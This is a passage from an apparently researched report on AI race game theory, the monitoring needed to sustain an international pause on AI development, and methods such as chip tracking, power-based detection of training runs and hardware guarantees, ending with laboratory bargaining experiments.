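A's expected payoff from racing alone is therefore 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which equals 0.5 when *C* is about 1.59. A does better by breaking a joint pause if *C* is below this threshold and by keeping the pause if *C* is above it. The table gives A's payoffs on either side of the threshold.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
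| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is 1 and a trust game when *C* is 3. *C* would have to be above about 8.9 for A to pause even if it was sure that B would race.

The threshold for keeping a joint pause also depends on the other quantities. Each row of the next table changes one thing about the example.

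| Change to the example | Leader keeps a joint pause if *C* is above | Laggard keeps it if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal states) | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Lead of 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| Lead of 0.2 | any value | 3.56 |

A lead makes pausing easier for the leader, who will probably win anyway, and harder for the laggard, whose only real chance is to race. With a lead of 0.2 and a *C* between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this region Subversion. Their other three regions are Preemption (both race), Trust (racing and pausing are both stable), and Safe Harmony (both pause).

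Preemption occurs over the widest range of *C* when the leader is only slightly ahead. At a lead of about 0.13, both states race unless *C* is above 3.1. As in the earlier models, close rivalry is dangerous, but under these formulas exact equality is not the worst case.

When one state is clearly ahead, negotiators therefore have to concentrate on what would make the laggard stop. One option is to promise it a share of the benefits. With a lead of 0.2, guaranteeing the laggard 30% of the value of winning, whoever wins, would reduce its threshold from 3.56 to 2.19. But the guarantee would have the same commitment problems as any promise by a state that is about to become much stronger.

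### Why a worse disaster may not deter

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state becomes more willing to pause as the harm from losing control grows, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the disaster makes no difference. Its two players each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system before the other does. The leader pays for deployment and takes the prize if the system is safe, but both players suffer equally if it is unsafe.

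Suppose the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 10, the system is safe with a probability of 80% and a disaster would cost each player 200. Going first is worth

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10

Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 200, or −40, so each player would rather deploy first at an expected loss of 10. If the disaster were twice as bad, deploying first would be worth −50 and letting the rival do so −80. The difference would still be 30, because the expected harm is the same whichever player deploys first.

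The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this example, the range runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If the disaster were twice as bad, it would run from 12.5 to 112.5.

A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's system had only a 70% chance of being safe, letting the rival go first would be worth −60, and the advantage of going first would rise from 30 to 50. This advantage grows with how bad a disaster would be, so the developers most worried about AI could have the strongest motive to race.

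The result changes if the players can expect each other to wait. Suppose each gets 0 if neither deploys. A player that expects its rival to wait then gets 0 by waiting and −10 by deploying, so it waits. This is a trust game, and the suicide region is where the players fail to coordinate. If the prize were above 62.5, deploying alone would be worth more than 0, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A disaster twice as bad would raise that threshold to 112.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes at which a trusted pause would hold, as well as the suicide region.

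*Strategic Preemption* is sceptical of voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged. It also distinguishes its setting from the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to *Strategic Preemption*, cooperation in the RAND model can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The RAND model lets players choose whether to start racing, while *Strategic Preemption* takes the rival's acceleration as given. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agreement could change what the rival does.

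The remedies in *Strategic Preemption* change the payoffs directly. A deposit that a developer forfeits by deploying without safety certification would have to be twice each player's loss from the disaster, which nobody could afford if the disaster were global ruin. Sharing the prize is more promising. In the paper's example, players would wait for the socially best time to deploy if the loser were guaranteed about 44% of the prize, and guaranteeing half would remove the advantage of going first.

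### Races between companies

Companies can change speed from month to month, which a model with a single choice can't capture. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, or advancing only as fast as safety research does.

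Suppose full-speed progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%, while safety research moves half as fast. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 5% and 10%, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival kept racing. These ranges correspond, in order, to the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the case in which each side holds back whatever the other does.

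If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2.5% and 5%. Faster safety research therefore makes cooperation easier and the technology safer, partly because firms give up less by keeping pace with it. Hidden progress makes cooperation harder. In the middle range, pacing fails if a firm can conceal its new models long enough to build a lead before its rival can respond.

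Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the danger comes from rivalry. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety, and research on more capable models. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow the common rule on research spending that is best for them as a group, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

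In Gan's model, companies race because each wants the commercial prize and because each ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaged across two methods of calculation. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These percentages are less empirical than they look, because Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest's estimated effect therefore includes all the speed that the model's other motives can't explain. If real companies race partly out of overconfidence or national pride, the calculation will include the resulting speed in the effect of the prize.

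One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. This result depends less on the exact percentages than the earlier ones do. Devoting computing power to safety is also a poor substitute for limiting speed. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

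### Voluntary commitments and their sanctions

Other models use evolutionary game theory. Players imitate more successful strategies rather than rationally calculating the best one, so those strategies spread through the population. Researchers use these models to study what habits an industry might settle into.

*To regulate or not* (2019) sets out a basic model of an AI race. Safe developers pay for precautions and move slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a disaster in which they lose everything and no one else is harmed. Two developers who make the same choice split the final prize equally. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the prize matters far more than earlier income, two unsafe developers each get a share worth 1.5 times as much per round of work, because they finish sooner, but each may lose it in a disaster. Both are therefore better off being safe if the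 risk of disaster is above one third.

Imitation doesn't reliably lead developers to safe behaviour. In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the unsafe ones do better as long as the risk is below about 78%. Developers therefore tend to copy unsafe behaviour when the risk is between 33% and 78%, although they would all gain by being safe. Within this range, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67%. Above that, it is a trust game in which the population still tends to settle on racing.

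*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses this model to compare two kinds of punishment. Players who punish all unsafe behaviour can improve safety in the dangerous middle range. But they also suppress risk-taking when the risk is below one third, where faster development would be better for everyone by the model's measure. A regulator could avoid this only by knowing the risk in advance, which is hardest when a technology is new.

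Han and colleagues' alternative is a voluntary agreement. Developers can promise to act safely, and only those that break their promise are penalized. Either the other developer or an outside institution can impose the penalty, which slows the cheater's development. Developers that are willing to commit have no obligation to act safely when competing with one that refuses. Han and colleagues found that this arrangement produces more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without discouraging useful risk-taking elsewhere.

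The result is encouraging for ordinary product safety, but much less so for a disaster that would harm everyone. A developer that refused to promise would then endanger all those that had, so leaving it unpunished would no longer be harmless. Han and colleagues also modeled imitation in a population of 100, which is a poor guide to how two governments would behave when they may have only one chance to get an agreement right.

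### Which game is it?

A developer that says it would like to stop but can't while others continue might be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common assumption that it must be in a prisoner's dilemma. The useful test is what the developer would do if it were sure its rivals had stopped.

Some models make racing the best choice by leaving out the harm a country's own AI could do to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety then always loses security, whatever its rival does, so the prisoner's dilemma follows from the definition. The model may describe how some officials think, but it can't show that racing is wise for a country that might be destroyed by its own system.

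Adding a shared disaster makes a trust game possible but does not guarantee one. In Roussel and colleagues' example with equal states, the disaster is shared at every value of *C*, yet the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.59. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests only that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

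The amount by which a party's own restraint reduces the total risk matters more. In the same example, if B pauses, racing by A raises the risk of disaster from zero to 12.3%. If B is already racing, A joining in raises it only from 12.3% to 15%. The same disaster therefore gives a state about four and a half times as strong a reason not to break a pause as not to join a race. So it can be rational for a state both to race against a rival that won't stop and to keep an agreement with one that will.

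When there are several competitors, restraint by any one of them matters less. If A expects C and D to keep racing, B's promise to pause removes only part of the danger, and A may still race for the same reason it would race against B. So an agreement among all serious competitors can be a trust game even when an agreement between any two of them would fail.

The third disputed assumption is the size of the prize. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) questioned whether the winner could dominate the losers completely. Katzke and Futerman themselves set demanding conditions for a decisive advantage. AI would have to increase military power suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. If it did neither, the winner's advantage would be smaller. In Roussel and colleagues' example, an advantage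 of 0.3 would be small enough for equal states to keep a joint pause at any value of *C*.

This criticism can also weaken some arguments for restraint. Katzke and Futerman attribute much of the danger of racing to the decisive advantage itself. If AI brings no such advantage, rivals have less reason to attack, and an escaped system may be less powerful. Doubts about the advantage reduce the temptation to break a pause, but they may also make a pause seem less urgent.

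An AI race could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, depending on who is racing. A trust game is plausible between two governments that both fear losing control. It is less plausible between companies, because there are more of them and their owners would bear only a small part of the harm to the public.

### What the numbers can establish

None of these models has measured inputs for the quantities that matter most, but they can still refute a general claim. In Roussel and colleagues' model, rational states sometimes pause, so anyone who says that rational states will always race has to explain which of its assumptions makes the model irrelevant. The models are also fairly good guides to the direction of an effect. Several quite different ones imply that a smaller prize for the winner favours restraint, which makes that result more credible than any single threshold the models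 produce.

The models can't establish which game the United States and China are in today. Roussel and colleagues put the risk from racing at 15%, but they note that median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often nearer 5%. With *C* at 2, the equal states in the example are in a trust game if the risk is 15% and in a prisoner's dilemma if it is 5%. The game also depends on what leaders believe, and *C* has to combine their fear of disaster with how badly they want to win. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and government actions as signs that the perceived cost is rising, but these can't supply a value for *C*.

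The models also treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election may choose differently from a state that cares about its long-term survival. A government might have good reason to keep a pause and still break it because its leaders would leave office before the consequences arrived.

Even within the trust game, how much assurance each side needs depends on the missing numbers. In the example with equal states and a 15% risk, if *C* is 2, A should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that B will pause too. This threshold falls to 48% if *C* is 3 and to 20% if *C* is 5. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs imply a threshold of 11%. Governments could therefore agree that they were in a trust game and still disagree widely about how much monitoring they needed before they could safely pause.

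## How much monitoring a pause in AI development would need

How much monitoring a pause needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat and how long the other side has to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculated both for a proposed 36-month pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. Both countries stop work on more capable AI but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps growing. At each review date, either country can secretly resume the paused work. The table gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

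| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan derived these payoffs from assumed values. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.

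Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own work. It then gets 1.0 instead of the 0.6 it would get by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

### The least that deters and the most that both will pay for

Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if a country were cheating, and let *w* be the response window in months. The cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability *e*^(−*mw*), and then gets 3.2. If monitors find the breach in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

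3.2*e*^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to *e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, and so

*mw* ≥ 0.383

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, monitors would need 31 months on average to find a breakout, and would have only a 32% chance of finding it in time. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a cheat that gets caught loses 1.5, while one that succeeds gains 0.7.

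A government might still cheat because it misjudged its chances or wanted to win more than Gan assumes. If there were only just enough monitoring to deter cheating under Gan's assumptions, that government would succeed about 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

The countries would not accept that much monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a joint pause gives each 1.5 more than a race would, so they would accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Even monitoring at that level would catch a cheat within 12 months only 49% of the time.

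The least monitoring that deters a breakout, 0.383/*w*, equals the most that both countries will pay for, 0.056, when the window *w* is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, deterring a breakout costs more than the pause is worth, and the countries race.

### Why the window shrinks

A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In Gan's calibration, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

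Computing power doubles every six months during the pause. If the country that is behind starts cheating later, it has more chips to use and needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least *m* that deters | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
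| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Since a race is worth 1.0, the countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. That is well short of the five years in "Plan A", a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Inspectors who are fast enough at the start may be too slow later. If they take ten months to detect a breakout, they can stop one that begins in the first month but not one that begins in month 12.

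If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a breakout to succeed before the leader's scheduled restart. If it cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months and the pause would never begin. Cooperation would end at month 14.8 if a country needed a month to restart its programme after a finding, and at month 10.9 if it needed two.

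The growth of compute is therefore worth negotiating over. In this model, cooperation would end at month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months. An agreement that also stopped both sides from adding chips would remove the reason the window shrinks in the model.

### Near-equal rivals and shared safety research

Near-equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, relying entirely on its own research, would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither side would pay for that much at the cost Gan assumes. At half that cost, a 3.45-month window to respond would be enough, so the two sides could reach an agreement.

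If the two countries were equally capable, either would be ahead as soon as it cheated, so how long a pause could last depends on how big a lead would be decisive. If a six-month lead were enough, no pause could start. If a 12-month lead were needed, cooperation could last until month 12.4, and if an 18-month lead were needed, until month 22.8.

Unequal stakes also weaken the agreement. If the follower could expect 45% of strategic control instead of 50%, cooperation would end at month 10.8. This matches Fearon's result on lopsided treaties.

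A pause can also last longer if the agreement covers safety research. Gan considers a term that commits the follower to matching the leader's safety research for as long as both comply. In his simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. If the risk is assumed to be 10%, that reduction raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes breakout less tempting and both sides willing to pay more for monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then enough, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. The term would still be worth having if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by a quarter.

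### How far to trust the dates

Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and he doesn't offer the dates as predictions. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because the window shrinks in every variant he tried that had one.

The model assumes that findings are public and always true. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a false alarm ending the pause, whether or not anyone is cheating. A joint pause would be worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0, or 2.35. The monitoring needed for deterrence would stay the same, since a false alarm could also cut short a real breakout, but the two sides would pay for less of it. The necessary window would rise to about 7.7 months, and cooperation would end around month 16. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

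Another assumption is that a follower gains something important by overtaking a leader that has stopped. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If being first to that level were all that mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

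The scenario in Gan's simulations uses risk figures far more extreme than the payoffs in the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start and 2.3% if they complete the pause. At first, a leader that believed these figures and discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race easier to survive, but the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4.

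Threatening to race can therefore deter cheating only if a government fears the race enough to want a pause, but not so much that it would never carry out the threat. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once. A punishment other than racing would avoid this problem.

### Counting chips

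Gan's *m* stands for everything real monitors would do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides that work into three tasks: keeping track of new chips, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and making sure nobody uses monitored chips to break the rules.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to registered data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, in the worst case, governments could halt production. That would also stop compute from growing and so keep Gan's window from shrinking.

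Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, so a small data centre may matter as much as a large one. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any.

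A camera can reveal a missing chip within hours, while a periodic count reveals it only at the next visit. Neither reveals chips that a government hid before counting began. A government could also falsely claim that some chips had been lost or destroyed, and an honest government might occasionally have to report real losses.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates inspections as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous coverage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote alternatives, including video tours directed by an auditor and short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips.

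Chips could also report their own location. A chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari thinks a software version is achievable in the near term. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten call the compute threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They expect searches for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

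A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. One satellite classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Public research has located the facilities housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, though they note that intelligence agencies may do better.

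The breaking point matters more as time passes, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year at present and would grow by 50% a year under a strict treaty. If 10,000 chips were just enough for a dangerous project today, about 1,100 would be enough in two years at the current rate, or about 4,400 under the treaty. A threshold that can be enforced with satellites today could therefore become unenforceable during a pause that bans large training runs but allows research on algorithms. This effect is separate from the growth of compute in Gan's model, and would shorten the response window further.

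Parshall is more optimistic about small sites, at least where inspectors can trust the data from the electricity grid. He studied clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. Each would use about as much electricity as 20 American households, day and night. Most businesses use much less at night, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, and the power company reduced the theft by more than 80% after it began comparing the electricity entering each part of the grid with the amount the meters recorded.

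A chip cluster behind the electricity meter of a large factory or office would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit sites that could hide one at random. The United States has about 235,000 sites that could each hide 16 chips, but a violator would need many of them to complete a large training run within two years. The table gives the number of inspections per year needed to find at least one of the violator's clusters within those two years with 95% probability, assuming no visit overlooks a cluster. It measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

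| Size of the hidden training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Halving the size above which training runs are forbidden roughly doubles the number of inspections needed, so the point at which enforcement breaks down depends partly on the inspection budget.

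Deterrence may need less than a 95% chance of detection. At the start of Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching the 10²⁶ run within 12 months is enough to deter a cheat. By the same arithmetic, that would take about 700 inspections a year. By month 18, when the window is 7.1 months, the same chance would take nearly 1,200 a year.

These numbers apply better to a government policing its own companies than to one checking on a rival, because Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power, and a cheating government could falsify its utilities' records.

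### What people might reveal

Hidden projects also need staff. Parshall estimates that 131 small sites would need at least one or two technicians working full time on repairs, as well as electricians and internet providers, who might notice something odd. Any of them could reveal the project, and so could researchers who found out about it.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can reveal things that meters can't record, such as what a project is for and whether a government plans to cheat. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both have strong precedent. But nobody can predict whether a warning will come before the first chip is installed or after the project has succeeded. A government can reduce the risk of exposure by involving few people and punishing leaks, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities leave fewer traces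 of every kind.

Intercepted communications would help less than one might expect, because most of a training cluster's traffic stays inside the building. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling equipment can help confirm a suspicion, but they have to be close to the site.

A monitoring method too unreliable to use alone can still help deter a breakout. Two independent methods that each had an 18% chance of detecting a breakout within a year would together have a 33% chance, slightly more than Gan's example requires at the start of the pause.

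### Checking what declared chips are doing

A pause would probably let companies keep serving customers with existing models, so inspectors would need to know whether the chips in a declared data centre were running those models or training a new one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that violators would want to use monitored clusters because so much of the world's compute is there.

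During AI training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the datacentre's power use rises and falls in a recognisable rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

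They also tried eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. On the same chips, a run would take about two to four times as long, giving the other side more time to respond. The main weakness of this evidence is that the power data came from a simulation, not a real data centre.

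Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor on real hardware, but on only one chip. He recorded the electric current the chip drew during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors of a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would face more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need to combine signals from many chips before acting on any of them.

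The method can also fail without anyone noticing. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the reference recording, the monitor may later classify training as normal. Inspectors therefore have to control the chip closely during that recording.

Inspectors can make some checks without recognising the workload. In compute accounting, an operator declares what every chip did, inspectors repeat a sample of the work, and the operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The repeat runs would need a data centre that both governments trust, and none exists yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) pursues a related approach of monitoring the data going in and out of a cluster from outside the chips. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that a group could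 serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. Ansari lists several methods, including training an existing model further and giving it more computing power each time someone uses it. Even a power meter that perfectly distinguished training from ordinary use would miss some of these methods, so the rules would have to cover them too.

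### Guarantees built into the hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The second processor could keep a trustworthy record of the chip's work. In principle, it could also report violations of the agreement almost immediately, or prevent them by blocking forbidden work.

Each government would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design or found one later. *Part III* of a series on these guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rival countries could design the processor together, or that each could supply its own and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

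As of 2026, these guarantees are still being researched. Ansari considers the designs technically plausible but says they have no working prototypes, and he gives the same rating to off-switches built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. He cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, they would come into wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

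Until then, governments would have to make up for the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors inside data centres can often replace the more advanced tools. An early pause therefore depends more on whether governments would allow inspection than on whether it is technically possible.

### Why a rule that is easier to break may be safer

Aarne and Petrie argue that a chip that can only report a violation may be better than one that cannot break the rules, because the temptation to cheat comes from the lead a violator can build before others respond.

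In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating first is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *P*, where *P* is the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable if *P* is below 0.74. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3, which seems more realistic than treating it as equal to a catastrophe, *P* would have to be below 0.68.

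If the chips only report what they do, a side that discovers cheating can restart at once, so *P* stays fairly close to one half. If the chips enforce the rules and one side secretly finds a way around them, the honest side's chips remain locked, and unlocking them may take months. By Gan's figures, a two-month delay in restarting would make cooperation end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9, and a delay of more than about five months would prevent the pause from starting. The disadvantage would be smaller if the built-in rules were so hard to defeat that a breakout was unlikely.

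Verification without enforcement leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately switch all of these chips to forbidden work, and the resulting race might be faster and more dangerous than the one they had stopped. Aarne and Petrie also accept that rules built into the chips would be safer if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, because no inspector could raise the alarm in time. In 2025, they didn't think that scenario was particularly plausible.

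## What laboratory experiments show about broken bargains

Calculations of how much monitoring would deter a breach assume that governments weigh gains and losses as game theory says they should. Nobody can experiment on governments, but economists and political scientists have tested the theory on people who bargain for money. The researchers set the payoffs, decide who can make a binding promise and randomly assign players to different versions of a game. The players are mostly students, who typically earn $10 to $25 for about an hour's play.

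### Equal splits and bargaining power

Nash's solution gives more to a party that would do better without a deal. In laboratory experiments, that party usually gets more, but its advantage is smaller than the solution predicts. Economists offer two explanations. Many people think an equal split is fair, and it is also a focal point, meaning an outcome both sides expect because it stands out.

A tendency toward even splits could affect what developers do before AI talks begin. In the earlier example, two developers each spent 0.03 on extra data centres because a stronger position in the race gained them 0.05 in the negotiation. If a stronger position shifted the division only half as far as Nash's solution implies, it would gain them 0.025, which is less than the 0.03 they would spend, so neither would build. It is unknown whether governments favour even splits as strongly as experimental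 subjects do.

Rubinstein's prediction about patience has held up better, as Kim and colleagues' experiment showed. Schelling's advice to limit one's own options also works, but people hesitate to use it. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let the player who receives an offer commit in advance to refusing low ones. In theory, that player can then demand as much as someone making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but in practice players who could commit demanded less.

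### A longer future and a permanent power shift

In Fearon's model of preventive war, patience makes a declining side more likely to fight. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this with 72 students, split evenly between two versions of a game.

Player A, the rising side, offers player B a share of one unit. If B accepts, they may divide another unit in the next round. If B refuses, each loses 0.2 and a lottery gives one of them the current unit and all later ones. A's chance of winning the lottery is 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from then on. After each round, the game continues with a probability of 0.3 in the short version and 0.7 in the long one. This probability serves as a discount factor.

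In the long version, B can expect 2.13 units from fighting at once but only 1.56 from accepting an offer of the whole first unit, so B should fight no matter what A offers. In the short version, fighting is worth 0.80 units and accepting the same offer is worth 1.07. B should therefore accept any offer of at least 0.73, and A should make such an offer.

Each student played every other student in the session once, then again in a second set of matches. In the first set, B refused just over half of the opening offers in both versions. In the second, B refused 63% in the long version and 51% in the short one, a difference that could still be chance. Among offers of at least 0.7, B refused 61% in the long version and 35% in the short one, a difference much less likely to be chance. The short version had more fighting than predicted partly because A offered too little, averaging only 0.63 in the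 second set.

Experience therefore seems to have brought the students' behaviour closer to what the theory predicts, which in the long version meant more fighting. Tingley also ran the long version with students on a game theory course. Those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games refused about 9 percentage points more often, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Experience may not make negotiators safer when power is shifting.

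A fight reduced the two players' combined payoff by 0.4 units in both versions, but that was 28% of the total they could expect to divide in the short version and only 12% in the long one. Some of the extra fighting in the long version may have happened because fighting destroyed a smaller share of the total, and not because B feared a long decline.

### Commitment and private information

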